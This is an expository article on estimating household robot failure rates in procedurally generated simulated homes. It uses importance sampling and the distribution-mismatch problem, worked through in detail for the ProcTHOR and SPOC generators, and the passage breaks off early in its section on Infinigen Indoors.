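# Household robot failure rates measured in procedurally generated homes

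## Why a robot's failure probability needs a distribution over homes

A household robot's policy is the program that turns its observations (camera images, joint angles, an instruction in words) into actions. Most new policies are neural networks. Nobody can tell by inspecting a network how often the robot will drop a glass or get stuck behind a chair, so developers have to test it. A rollout is one attempt by a policy at one task in one scene. Rollouts in real homes are slow and sometimes break things, so developers run many of them in simulators, which compute the physics and draw what the robot's cameras would see.

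Researchers can test household robots in simulated homes made by a generator, a program that outputs a different furnished home on every run. Some generators follow rules, some use optimization, and some prompt a language model. Papers on robot policies now report success and failure rates over hundreds or thousands of generated homes. The meaning of such a rate depends on which homes were used and how often each one appeared.

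A robot's failure probability also depends on the failure event, the rule that decides whether a rollout counts as failed. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tests a small robot arm on a table. When the arm has to put one object next to another, the attempt fails if any other object shifts by more than an inch. A more lenient rule would give a lower failure rate from the same rollouts.

With the rule fixed, write $h$ for a home together with everything in it when the rollout starts, $f(h)$ for the chance that the policy fails there, and $p(h)$ for the probability of meeting that home. The failure probability is then an average over homes:

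$$P = \sum_h p(h)\, f(h)$$

The chance that the policy fails at its task in home $h$ is $f(h)$. The probabilities $p(h)$ of the different homes make up the base distribution, which describes the policy's environment.

Suppose a world has two kinds of home, and an invented policy fails in 0.2 percent of rollouts in open flats with clear floors and in 10 percent in cluttered houses with toys, bags and cables on the floor. If a tenth of homes are cluttered, $P$ = 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.0118, a little over 1 percent. If six in ten are cluttered, $P$ = 0.4 × 0.002 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.0608, about 6 percent. Both figures are correct for the same policy, and they differ only because the mix of homes does.

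A slower, more careful policy might fail in 2 percent of rollouts in either kind of home. It would fail more often than the other policy in the tidy world but only a third as often in the cluttered one. Which policy is better therefore depends on $p$.

### The price of a rare failure

Plain Monte Carlo sampling estimates $P$ by drawing $N$ homes from $p$, running one rollout in each, and dividing the number of failures by $N$. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error, as a fraction of $P$, is $\sqrt{(1-P)/(NP)}$. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) gives this formula along with the other standard definitions. For rare failures, the error is close to one over the square root of the number of failures seen, so a hundred failures give an error of about 10 percent regardless of how many rollouts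 were needed.

Measuring a small failure probability can take a great many rollouts. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated a Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, walking over bumps and hollows. A rollout failed if the body sank below 15 centimetres or tipped past about 75 degrees, if the body or a thigh hit something with more than 80 newtons of force, or if the robot got stuck or ran out of time. Their starting policy failed in about 3.6 rollouts out of 10,000, so observing one failure takes roughly 2,800 rollouts on average, and observing a hundred takes about 280,000. A single physical robot doing one rollout a minute, day and night, would need more than six months to produce a hundred failures.

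Most household policies are far less reliable than people would want from a machine in their kitchen. In *SceneSmith* (2026), which describes a scene generator made of language-model agents, a simple pick-and-place policy succeeded in 16 percent of 100 generated scenes. Plain Monte Carlo needs few trials to estimate an 84 percent failure rate, but it will need many more as policies approach that reliability.

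### Importance sampling and its weights

The usual way round the cost is importance sampling. The tester draws homes from some other distribution $q$ that favours trouble, collects failures faster, and then corrects for having gone looking for them:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } h_i]\;\frac{p(h_i)}{q(h_i)}$$

The fraction $p/q$ is the importance weight. If a home is five times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, it gets a weight of one fifth. The expected value of the weighted result is still $P$, because $\sum_h q(h)\,\frac{p(h)}{q(h)}\,f(h) = \sum_h p(h) f(h) = P$. This holds only if $q$ gives some probability to every home that $p$ allows and in which the policy can fail, because a home that is never sampled cannot be weighted.

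In the invented world, suppose the tester draws open and cluttered homes equally often, so $q$ is 0.5 for each, and 1,000 rollouts come out exactly as expected.

| Kind of home | Rollouts | Failures | Weight if 10% of homes are cluttered | Weighted failures | Weight if 60% are cluttered | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 500 | 1 | 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
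| Cluttered | 500 | 50 | 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 | 10 | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 51 | | 11.8 | | 60.8 |

Dividing by 1,000 gives 1.18 percent and 6.08 percent, the same answers as before. In the tidy world, plain sampling would have produced about 12 failures instead of 51, and the weighted estimate has less than half the variance of the plain one. Both answers come from the same 51 failures and differ only because of $p$, which is in the numerator of every weight. A tester who does not know $p$ can still run the 1,000 rollouts and learn a good deal about where the policy fails, but cannot compute the weights needed to estimate the failure probability.

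In the robot-dog study, He and colleagues trained a small network to predict which bumps were dangerous and tested those more often. The starting policy failed at least 681 times in about 120,000 rollouts, whereas plain sampling would have produced around 43 failures. A drawback of weighting is that a few heavily weighted trials can dominate the total. In their companion experiment with a physical arm, 50 weighted trials gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

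The base distribution for the robot dog is uniform over a grid of 10,000 possible bumps that the researchers chose, with ten values each for distance ahead, sideways offset, radius and height. The figure of 3.6 in 10,000 is a sound estimate of how often the dog fails on that grid, but He and colleagues warn that such a pool of candidates may not match the conditions a robot meets once deployed.

The same problem arises in work with stricter guarantees. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a confidence the tester picks in advance. The derivation needs a base distribution $p$ whose values the tester can compute, and a good choice of the sampling distribution $q$ cannot supply it. For their example of a car braking behind another car, they make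 $p$ uniform. This is reasonable for testing the mathematics, but the certificate then covers a world in which every permitted starting gap and speed is equally likely.

### Recorded traffic and unrecorded homes

People who test self-driving cars calculate failure probability the same way, but they have much better data for estimating $p$. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) estimated the chance of a dangerously close encounter on a stretch of the I-80 highway in California. They trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in real traffic recordings collected by the US Department of Transportation, and used the spread among those networks as a distribution of driving styles. Importance sampling gave them 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

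They say the resulting number is "only meaningful insofar as" one can estimate the base distribution $p$. They assumed part of their own, namely the distributions of the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds. If $p$ is wrong, they add, the method can still find dangerous situations. The estimated failure rate would be wrong, but the list of dangers would still be useful, and the same is true of a wrong distribution over homes.

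Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use accident statistics as well as ordinary driving data. Ordinary driving data contains very few crashes, so a traffic model that fits it can still produce crashes at the wrong rate. Their simulated drivers sometimes overlook a neighbouring vehicle, as human drivers do. The researchers scale the probability of each type of human error up or down, by at most a factor of two per round, and rerun the simulation until its mix of crash types matches real accident statistics. This ties $p$ to data from outside the simulator. According to *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator built on the same principle, tests that lack such data and rely on predefined scenarios give unreliable crash rates, because the scenarios do not occur in the proportions of real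 driving.

No comparable record of home layouts and clutter is in general use, though parts of one exist. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated homes from Swiss Dwellings, a dataset of real apartment plans with walls, doors, windows and fixtures. The furniture and loose objects come from a catalogue, not from real homes.

The benchmark's floor plans are not a representative sample of Swiss apartments. From 3,400 plans, the researchers dropped about 600 that failed an automatic check or that their software could not furnish. They then picked 2,100 for variety, capping each building site's share and preferring plans unlike those already chosen. This is sensible for a benchmark, which should include unusual apartments, but it makes such apartments more common in the benchmark than in Switzerland.

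Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) also recorded the contents of homes. In *LIVIN*, they made detailed digital copies of 30 lived-in homes, with 12,808 objects in 319 rooms. They count 3.70 objects per square metre, including furniture, compared with 0.82 in ProcTHOR, a widely used generator with many hand-set probabilities. The difference is large enough to worry anyone who tests robots in generated homes, though part of it may come from how thoroughly each team counted. In the same comparison, two older collections also based on real interiors have densities of 0.38 and 1.63. Thirty homes are enough to show that real rooms are sometimes very full, but far too few to estimate how often.

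Companies may end up with better data on homes than researchers have. For *Project Go-Big*, the humanoid robot maker Figure collects video of people in homes with a partner that owns more than 100,000 residential units. Figure gathers the video to train its robots, but hours of useful footage do not amount to a count of how homes are laid out and how much lies on the floor.

Some of the difficulty of sampling real homes is probably permanent. A highway camera can film every car that passes, but filming a living room requires the household's consent, and a household that agrees may well tidy up first.

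### The generator as a stand-in

In practice the generator fills the gap. Every generator defines a distribution over homes, whether or not its authors ever write one down: run it for long enough and each kind of home turns up with some frequency $g(h)$. Testing a policy in generated homes amounts to putting $g$ where $p$ should be. That gives two quantities which are easy to confuse. The generator failure rate is the probability that the policy fails when the home comes out of the generator:

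$$P_G = \sum_h g(h)\, f(h)$$

The population failure rate is the probability that it fails in the homes where the robot will actually work, the population of homes, each counted by its share of use. With $r(h)$ for that share,

$$P_H = \sum_h r(h)\, f(h)$$

The population of homes depends on who wants to know the failure probability. A landlord with 500 identical studio flats and a care service for elderly people in old farmhouses have different $r$, and so different $P_H$ for the same robot.

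The difference between the two rates is $\sum_h [g(h) - r(h)]\, f(h)$. It is zero if the two distributions agree or if the policy fails equally often in every home. Otherwise it is zero only by coincidence, and it can be positive or negative. More testing does not shrink it. Suppose that in the invented world a tenth of the generator's homes are cluttered, while six in ten of the customers' homes are. A million rollouts would estimate $P_G$ at 1.18 percent, give or take 0.02 of a percentage point, but $P_H$ would still be 6.08 percent because the error bar applies only to the generator's homes. Bounding the difference requires outside data on real homes, such as housing surveys.

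All of this holds even if the simulator's physics is perfect. In practice, simulators get friction, lighting and contact somewhat wrong, so the simulated $f(h)$ also differs from the real one in the same home. Fixing that error would not change the mismatch between $g$ and $r$.

### Training, ranking and absolute rates

How much the mismatch matters depends on whether people use the generated homes to train policies, rank policies, or estimate how often a policy will fail.

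Training depends least on getting the distribution exactly right. Practice homes mainly need to be varied, and if they cover what the policy will later encounter, their exact proportions are secondary. Hickok cites MolmoB0T, a policy trained without any real demonstrations that succeeded in 79.2 percent of pick-and-place attempts on real robots. He and colleagues illustrate the value of variety with a toy classification task. Their two training sets had the same size and the same ratio of exceptional to ordinary examples, but one drew its exceptions from ten regions and the other from a single region. On the nine regions that only the first set covered, the model trained on it got 77 percent right and the other model got 45 percent. The first set had less variety among its ordinary examples, and its model did worse on those, getting 71 percent right against the other model's 92.

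Ranking policies requires more of a simulator, but the ranking can be right even when the measured failure rates are wrong. A simulator that halved every policy's failure rate would still put them in the right order. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) compares policies this way during development, using many procedurally generated scenes to make overfitting to any one scene harder. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a strong correlation between simulated and real results. *SceneSmith* compares its policy, which scored 16 percent, with a deliberately worsened version that scored 12 percent in the same 100 scenes, and takes the difference as proof that the test can distinguish good policies from bad ones. This is weak evidence, because chance could produce a gap of four scenes in 100.

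A simulator can rank policies correctly and still misstate their success rates. In Hickok's test, five policies trained without real data from his setup ran both on the physical arm and in a simulated copy of his workspace. The simulation ranked all five correctly but overstated every policy's success rate, by between 9 and 31 percentage points. Simulators don't always get the ranking right either. Hickok points to another five-policy study, with 1,115 real rollouts, in which an established simulator called SIMPLER agreed only weakly with the real robot's ranking. Rankings can also change without any simulator error, as when the two invented policies above swapped places because the share of cluttered homes changed.

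A buyer, an insurer or a regulator would ask for the robot's absolute failure rate. Of the uses for the measurements, estimating this rate depends most on $p$, because every home's share enters the calculation directly. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) argues that simulation alone cannot support rigorous claims about real-world performance. It proposes pairing a small number of real trials with simulated trials of the same task in the same surroundings, measuring the simulator's error, and correcting the large simulated sample accordingly. For a household robot, this would correct for inaccurate friction and lighting. It would correct for the wrong mix of homes only if the real trials took place in a fair sample of the homes where the robot will work.

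## ProcTHOR: homes drawn from hand-written probabilities

*ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that lays out and furnishes whole houses inside AI2-THOR, an older simulator in which robots can pick up, open and push objects. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its appendix lists almost every probability the program uses. With other generators, people usually have to infer the distribution over homes from the output.

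ProcTHOR makes a house through a chain of random draws, each depending on the ones before it (the vertical bar means "given"):

$$g(h) = g(\text{rooms})\; g(\text{floor plan} \mid \text{rooms})\; g(\text{furniture} \mid \text{floor plan})\; g(\text{small objects} \mid \text{furniture})$$

A final check then discards some houses. The team took one group of numbers from counts in rooms that artists had modelled for older simulators, and chose the rest by hand, in several cases after looking at the generated houses. They fitted none of these factors to a housing survey, real floor plans or scans of real interiors.

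Deitke and colleagues wrote the procedures by hand because they found this more reliable and flexible than deep-learning methods, both for placing objects from their own library and for making houses more complex than those in existing datasets. The proportions in ProcTHOR come from their judgement, whereas a generator trained on recorded floor plans would have taken its proportions from its dataset.

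### Rooms and floor plan

The program starts each house from a room specification, a hand-written tree that lists the rooms, which of them must connect, and how large each is relative to its neighbours. There are 16 specifications, covering houses of one to ten rooms, and the program picks one with probability proportional to its sampling weight. These weights determine how common a studio or a ten-room house is, so they probably affect $g$ more than anything else in the program. The appendix gives neither their values nor a source for them.

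Next comes a rectangle for the outer walls. For a house with $n$ rooms, the program usually draws each side, in whole metres, with equal probability from the range

$$\max\!\left(2,\; 3\sqrt{n} - 1.5\right) \;\text{ to }\; 3\sqrt{n} + 1.5$$

Some specifications have their own ranges instead. The square root makes the area grow in proportion to the number of rooms. The 3 is the average side length of a room in metres, for which Deitke and colleagues cite no data.

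The program then cuts rectangles out of the corners so that not every house is rectangular. The number of cuts is $10 \cdot \text{Beta}(n/2,\, 6)$, rounded to the nearest whole number, with parameters that are also hand-picked. (A beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1, and its two parameters control where they cluster.) A four-room house gets about two and a half cuts on average, and larger houses get more.

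ProcTHOR divides what remains into rooms using an algorithm that Lopes and colleagues published in 2010. The algorithm follows the tree, splitting the house into zones and then the zones into rooms. Growth weights set the approximate share of space each one gets. In an example from the appendix, a bedroom-and-bathroom zone and a kitchen-and-living-room zone each have weight 1, so each takes about half the house. Within the first zone, the bedroom has weight 3 and the bathroom has weight 2.

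Finally, the program stretches the whole plan by a factor drawn evenly from 1.6 to 2.2. For a four-room house, $3\sqrt{4} = 6$, so each side starts at 5, 6 or 7 metres, and a middling draw is 6 by 6. Stretching that by the average factor of 1.9 makes each side 11.4 metres. Before the corner cuts, the floor area is then about 130 square metres, with a possible range of 64 to 237. One cut removes about 14 square metres on average, though cuts can overlap, so a typical four-room house ends up at roughly 100 square metres. With the growth weights in the example, a fifth of that goes to the bathroom, making it larger than many people's living rooms.

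Deitke and colleagues stretched the plans to give the robot more space to move around in. Without stretching, the 6 by 6 house would have 36 square metres for four rooms, which is cramped. They set the maximum stretch factor by eye, capping it at 2.2 because houses above that often looked too empty. The stretching affects failure rates because a robot that gets stuck in tight spaces will get stuck less often in the widened houses.

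### Doors and ceilings

The tree specifies which rooms must connect and which preferably should not, and the program picks at random among the remaining options. Between a kitchen and a living room, it leaves the boundary open or adds a frame without a door, each with probability 0.375, and adds a door with probability 0.25. Every other connection gets a door. The team wrote these probabilities by hand, reasoning that a bathroom in full view of the next room would be unrealistic. Each door's position along the wall and opening direction are uniformly random. The front door is permanently closed.

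Ceiling height, in metres, comes from

$$c = 2.5 + 4.5 \cdot \text{Beta}(1.25,\, 5.5)$$

The mean of this beta distribution is 1.25 / 6.75 = 0.185, so the mean ceiling height is 2.5 + 4.5 × 0.185 = 3.33 metres. This is one of the few steps the team based on the real world. They chose the minimum and the mean from "the typical height of an American apartment", without giving a figure for it, and let heights reach 7 metres so that some training houses would have much higher ceilings.

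The minimum ceiling height in ProcTHOR is about 8 feet 2 inches, and the mean is about 10 feet 11 inches. An ordinary eight-foot ceiling (2.44 metres) is therefore slightly too low to occur, while about 15 percent of the houses have ceilings above four metres. Ceiling height may not affect a wheeled robot's movement much, but it affects the lighting in the robot's camera images because the program puts a lamp near the ceiling of every room.

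ProcTHOR uses real photographs only for the views through the windows. The team took these panoramas from photos of Seattle and San Francisco, with 16 at midday, five in evening or early-morning light and one at dusk or dawn.

### Furniture and walls

ProcTHOR has 1,633 objects of 108 types. For each type, the team rated how likely it is to appear in each kind of room, from 0 (never) to 3 (nearly always). A fridge in a bathroom gets 0, and a bed in a bedroom gets 3. They also noted whether the type belongs in a corner, along a wall or in the middle of the room, and whether a room may contain more than one. The program places some furniture as a unit, such as a dining table with its chairs, and there are 18 of these groups.

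The program furnishes each room separately, in rounds. In each round, it divides the free floor into rectangles and picks the largest with probability 0.8. Otherwise it picks one at random, favouring bigger ones. It then chooses an object or group that fits and suits the spot, places it, and subtracts its footprint from the free floor. The footprint includes a clearance of 35 centimetres on every side for something in the middle of a room, or 50 centimetres in front for something against a wall or in a corner. A single armchair in the middle of the floor can face only four directions.

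After the furniture, the program hangs windows, then paintings, then televisions. The number of attempts per room follows fixed probabilities, which again come from the team's judgement:

| Attempts per room | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture or furniture groups | | 0.5% | | | 1% | 2% | 10% | 86.5% |
| Windows (not in bathrooms) | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% | | | | | |
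| Paintings | 5% | 10% | 50% | 25% | 10% | | | |

If a room has no television yet, the program tries to hang one with probability 0.8 in a living room, 0.4 in a bedroom, and 0.25 in a kitchen.

In the furniture row, rooms get an average of 6.8 rounds whatever their size, so large rooms stay sparse. A living room gets no more rounds on average than a bedroom a quarter of its size, which may run out of space before the rounds are over. Many rooms are large because the plans have already been stretched. Deitke and colleagues included low numbers of rounds because real homes sometimes have nearly empty rooms, but only one room in 200 gets a single round.

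### Things on surfaces

Only the frequencies for small objects have an empirical basis. Deitke and colleagues calculated them from the hand-modelled rooms of two older collections, AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR. For each pairing of an object type with a surface type, they divided the number of times the object appeared on such a surface by the number of such surfaces. If a tenth of all countertops had a toaster, the base frequency would be 0.10.

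These are the best-grounded numbers in ProcTHOR, but they are counts of what 3D artists decided to put in virtual rooms. AI2-iTHOR consists of single rooms and RoboTHOR of dorm-sized, maze-like scenes. Deitke and colleagues, who built ProcTHOR, think neither collection has scenes "representative of real-world homes".

The program also does not use the counts as they stand. It tries to place an object with probability

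$$p_{\text{base}} + b_{\text{house}} + b_{\text{surface}} + b_{\text{object}}$$

treating anything below 0 as never and anything above 1 as always. The house bias $b_{\text{house}}$ is drawn once per house and makes some houses tidier than others. It equals $-0.3 + 0.4 \cdot \text{Beta}(3.5,\, 1.9)$, which has a mean of about −0.04. The surface bias is 0.2 by default, 0.4 for shelving units and 0 for chairs and armchairs. The object bias is 0 for most types.

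For an object with a base frequency of 0.10 on a default surface such as a table, in a house of average tidiness, the chance is therefore 0.10 − 0.04 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.26. The sum is quite sensitive to the house and the surface:

| Surface | Tidiest possible house | Average house | Most cluttered possible house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair or armchair | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Table or other default surface | 0 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
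| Shelving unit | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The program tries up to five positions for the object and gives up if the object fits in none of them. If it places the object, it may add more of the same type, up to three in all.

Adding a constant to every frequency increases the rare ones by a larger factor than the common ones. An object that the artists put on one table in a hundred has a base frequency of 0.01 but a chance of about 0.17 in the average house. It was a tenth as common as the object in the table above in the hand-modelled rooms, and is about two thirds as common in ProcTHOR. Unusual pairings of object and surface become much more common, so the finished houses don't reproduce even the counted frequencies.

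The object biases serve a different purpose. Deitke and colleagues set them by hand so that the houses would contain more of the objects the robot has to find in their navigation tasks. House plants get an extra 0.25, basketballs and spray bottles 0.2, pots, pans and baseball bats 0.1, and bowls 0.05. This is sensible for training, because a robot can't practise finding a basketball in a house without one. In a test, however, a robot looking for a house plant has an easier job when there are plants in several rooms, and its failure rate then describes homes with unusually many plants.

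The house bias is a good idea that testers could build on, although its range of −0.3 to 0.1 is a guess. Mess in real homes presumably comes from the household, so a cluttered kitchen and a cluttered bedroom tend to go together. If the program decided about each surface independently, most houses would be about equally untidy, and the very messy ones, where a robot is likely to have the most trouble, would almost never appear.

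All of this clutter sits on furniture. The team marked small objects such as forks, pens and mugs as things that never go directly on the floor, and ProcTHOR has no step that scatters small objects there. In the previous section's invented example, toys, bags and cables on the floor caused most of the policy's failures.

The program made ProcTHOR-10K, a set of 10,000 houses, in an hour on one workstation with four graphics cards. Another 1,000 houses are for validation and 1,000 for testing. According to Deitke and colleagues, a house in the set has on average 76 objects (standard deviation 48) and 96 square metres of floor (standard deviation 74). Dividing the first average by the second gives about 0.8 objects per square metre, close to the 0.82 that Xu and colleagues counted.

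The team also stresses that the program can make more than 100 billion layouts and about 20 million combinations of grouped furniture. These figures describe the range of possible homes, but not how often each kind appears. A generator with 100 billion layouts could still produce cramped homes only once in a million draws.

### Homes that cannot occur

Once a house is complete, a validator checks that the robot can move around in it. It places the robot somewhere inside and searches outward over a grid of points 25 centimetres apart. Every room must contain at least five points that the robot can reach without moving any objects. If any room falls short, the program discards the house and makes a new one from the same room specification.

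Reusing the specification after a rejection preserves the intended mix of specifications. Large houses have more rooms that could be blocked, so drawing a fresh specification each time would make them rarer than the weights intend. Within each specification, the validator still removes every house with a blocked room, and the appendix does not say how many houses it removes.

Several kinds of home therefore have probability zero. No house in ProcTHOR-10K has a second floor, so a robot tested in it cannot fall down the stairs. Deitke and colleagues list this as a limitation and planned to add more floors. No house has a room closed off by a laundry basket or a badly placed sofa. The required clearances also prevent a free-standing armchair from being placed 20 centimetres from a bookcase. Chairs can be tucked under a table because they belong to a group, and the clearance applies around the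 group as a whole.

Homes like these may be a small share of the population and still account for most of the failures. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of real homes outside the generator's support, $P_{\text{out}}$ the failure rate in them, and $P_{\text{in}}$ the failure rate in the rest. Then

$$P_H = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{in}} + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose that 5 percent of real homes have a blocked or nearly blocked room, and that a policy fails in 60 percent of rollouts in those homes and 1 percent elsewhere. Its failure rate across all homes is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0395, or about 4 percent. If the generator reproduces the other 95 percent of homes exactly but never produces one with such a room, the measured failure rate will be about 1 percent however many rollouts are run. The test will miss about three quarters of the failures that customers would see, and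 importance weights cannot correct this because the sample contains none of the missing homes to reweight.

The validator is easier to defend for ranking policies than for measuring the absolute failure rate. If there is no way into the bedroom, every policy fails to fetch the slippers, so the rollout doesn't help rank them. The failure should still count toward the absolute rate, because the customer goes without slippers. Policies can also differ a lot in how they handle an obstacle: one stops and asks for help, another pushes the laundry basket down the hall, and a robot with an arm might pick the basket up. The validator removes the houses in which these differences would show.

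Some choices in ProcTHOR make houses harder. Stretched floor plans lengthen trips and add floor to search, and flattened frequencies put objects where a sensible searcher would not look first. The failure rate measured in generated houses could therefore be too high for one task and too low for another, and the appendix alone is not enough to tell which.

### A generator for training

Deitke and colleagues say they made the ProcTHOR dataset to train simulated robots in much more varied environments than before, so it would be unfair to fault it for not accurately representing the real housing stock. Researchers had been training in far fewer scenes (AI2-iTHOR has 120), and their policies tended to overfit, learning the particular training rooms and doing badly elsewhere.

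The main results are for ObjectNav, a task in which the robot is given the name of an object and has to find one in the house. A simple policy trained only in ProcTHOR-10K succeeded in 55.0 percent of attempts in RoboTHOR, compared with 47.0 percent for the previous best, which had trained on RoboTHOR's own scenes. In AI2-iTHOR the figures were 75.7 and 68.4 percent. ProcTHOR training also helped with moving objects by robot arm, raising success from 29.2 to 37.9 percent. In tidying a room back to an earlier state, the ProcTHOR-trained policy succeeded in only 3.8 percent of attempts, compared with 7.1 percent for the previous best. It reached 7.4 percent after more training in the benchmark's own scenes.

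Deitke and colleagues tested whether the number of houses mattered by training policies on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of them, each time until the policy succeeded in 80 percent of its training attempts. They then tested the policies in four other collections, including ArchitecTHOR and HM3D. ArchitecTHOR is a set of ten houses that professional 3D artists built for the project, and HM3D contains 1,000 scans of real buildings, mostly large houses.

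| Success in ObjectNav after training on | 10 houses | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-iTHOR (hand-modelled rooms) | 28.7% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 64.9% |
| RoboTHOR (maze-like apartments) | 8.5% | 20.9% | 33.1% | 44.5% |
| ArchitecTHOR (artist-built houses) | 11.3% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 27.0% |
| HM3D (scans) | 1.6% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 9.7% |

More houses clearly helped in three of the four collections. In the scans, 100 houses did about as well as 10,000.

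The last column also shows that a failure rate measured in training houses can greatly understate how often a policy fails in other homes. One policy failed in about 20 percent of attempts during training, 73 percent in artist-built houses and 90 percent in scans. Its failure rate was more than three times the training rate in every collection except AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR, and much higher than the training rate in those two as well. The mix of homes explains only part of the increase. The policy had practised in the training houses, and scans look quite different from computer-drawn rooms, so it may have failed to recognise things. After further training in HM3D's scenes, a ProcTHOR policy succeeded in 53 percent of attempts there, about level with the best competing entries.

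The team evidently considered generated houses useful for training but did not want to rely on them for the final test, so they created ArchitecTHOR. They asked artists for homes that mimic real ones. The validation houses average 121 objects and 111 square metres, which makes them about a third denser than ProcTHOR's. ArchitecTHOR's ten houses are far too few to estimate the rate of a rare failure, and their realism depends on the artists' judgement. MolmoSpaces, however, includes ProcTHOR's houses in a benchmark, and the HSSD team has measured how far those houses are from scans of real homes.

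### Changing the mix

Deitke and colleagues present the room specifications as a way to choose the distribution of houses, from studio apartments to "massive mansions". Users can change the proportions by writing new specifications or adjusting the weights. ProcTHOR therefore has no single base distribution, and a failure rate "in ProcTHOR houses" is incomplete without the settings.

Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPOC*, changed them. SPOC is a policy that learns by imitating a route planner with perfect knowledge of the house, and to train it they generated about 200,000 ProcTHOR houses with a much larger library of 41,133 objects. Their houses come from 14 layouts. The supplement to *SPOC* lists the frequencies, which the original appendix does not do for its 16 specifications:

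| Layouts | Frequency of each | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rooms; seven rooms; two bedrooms with two bathrooms; four rooms | 1/8 | 50% |
| Five rooms; two bedrooms with one bathroom; two versions of kitchen, living room and bedroom; bedroom with bathroom; kitchen with living room | 1/16 | 37.5% |
| Kitchen only; living room only; bedroom only; bathroom only | 1/32 | 12.5% |

The houses average 4.5 rooms. Each house type makes up exactly an eighth, a sixteenth or a thirty-second of the total, so someone chose these shares by hand rather than measuring them from real housing. One house in 32 consists of only a bathroom. No layout has more than three bedrooms, and none includes a hallway, because the only room types are kitchens, bathrooms, living rooms and bedrooms.

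How often each layout appears can change the measured failure rate. Suppose a policy that has to search the house for an object fails in 10 percent of rollouts in single rooms, 30 percent in houses of two to six rooms, and 60 percent in houses of seven or eight. With SPOC's frequencies, these groups make up 12.5, 62.5 and 25 percent of houses, so the overall failure rate is 0.125 × 0.10 + 0.625 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 35 percent. If all 14 layouts were equally common, the groups would make up 4/14, 8/14 and 2/14 of houses, and the rate would be about 29 percent.

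A tester can get both numbers from one batch of rollouts by reweighting the houses. Because the validator does not change the shares of the layouts, a house's importance weight is its layout's frequency in the target mix divided by its frequency in the sampled mix. To convert from the equal mix to SPOC's, a lone bathroom gets a weight of (1/32) / (1/14) = 0.44, and an eight-room house gets 1.75. Few features of a generated home can be corrected this easily, because for most of them nobody knows the frequency under the generator, let alone in real housing.

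SPOC's tasks are also filtered. In navigation tasks, the target has to be less than 1.1 metres from the floor, large enough to see and reachable by a path. The route planner then tries each task, and if it gets stuck, the task is normally discarded. This guarantees that every task has a solution, but the reported success rates leave out tasks the planner could not complete, some of which a person in the house might well have asked for.

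Training in more houses made the robot better at finding objects. Ehsani and colleagues compared two training sets of 100,000 practice runs each, and success was 43.5 percent with runs from 100 houses and 57.0 percent with runs from 10,000. They then tested two versions of the policy in the real world, in 88 trials at two locations. The version that relied on its cameras alone averaged 49.9 percent over four tasks in simulation and 39.5 percent in reality, but the difference varied widely by task. Success at finding objects was similar, at 55.0 percent in simulation and 50.0 percent in reality, and success at visiting every room was higher in reality (50.0 percent against 40.5). Success at picking things up fell from 90.1 to 46.7 percent, partly because the simulator counts any object within six centimetres of the gripper as picked up, while a real gripper has to hold it.

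These trials give some evidence about the physics and the camera images, but two locations are too few to show whether SPOC's layouts are too large or tidy to represent the homes where people would use such a robot.

The mix can also be narrowed to a single home. Allen Institute for AI's *Phone2Proc* generates many ProcTHOR houses based on a phone-app scan of a real interior. For the landlord with 500 identical studio flats, one scan would replace most of the guesswork about walls, doors and room sizes, but not about what tenants keep on their floors.

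## Infinigen Indoors: homes produced by an optimizer

Infinigen Indoors repeatedly rearranges a room to raise its score under a set of rules about what makes a room good, whereas ProcTHOR places each piece of furniture once and leaves it there. Raistrick, Mei and colleagues (2024) built Infinigen Indoors at Princeton University on top of Blender, a free 3D graphics program. It generates furniture and household objects using small programs with random parameters, so two lamps rarely have the same shape, while ProcTHOR picks objects from a fixed library.

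The optimizer makes it harder to say what a failure rate measured in these homes refers to. ProcTHOR's appendix lists most of its frequencies, but in Infinigen Indoors, how often a cluttered kitchen appears depends on the rules, the random changes tried during optimization, and when the optimizer stops.

### From a room graph to a furnished home

The program starts with a room graph, which lists the rooms and the connections between them. It samples the graph from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules, each with its own probability, for adding rooms to other rooms. The 2024 grammar can add a kitchen only to a dining room, and does so with probability 0.8. A home with one dining room therefore has a 20% chance of having no kitchen, and the grammar cannot produce a flat with a kitchen but no dining room, although many people live in such flats.

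A random subdivision of the floor area then gives a crude floor plan, which the optimizer improves. The optimizer next furnishes the rooms in stages, from large objects to small ones. *Hello Room*, a user guide from the Princeton Vision & Learning Lab, lists paintings, chairs and ceiling lights as examples of objects placed in the medium stage. The stages are greedy, meaning that each one keeps the results of earlier stages fixed. Once placed, a bookcase stays where it is even if another position would leave more space for the things around it.

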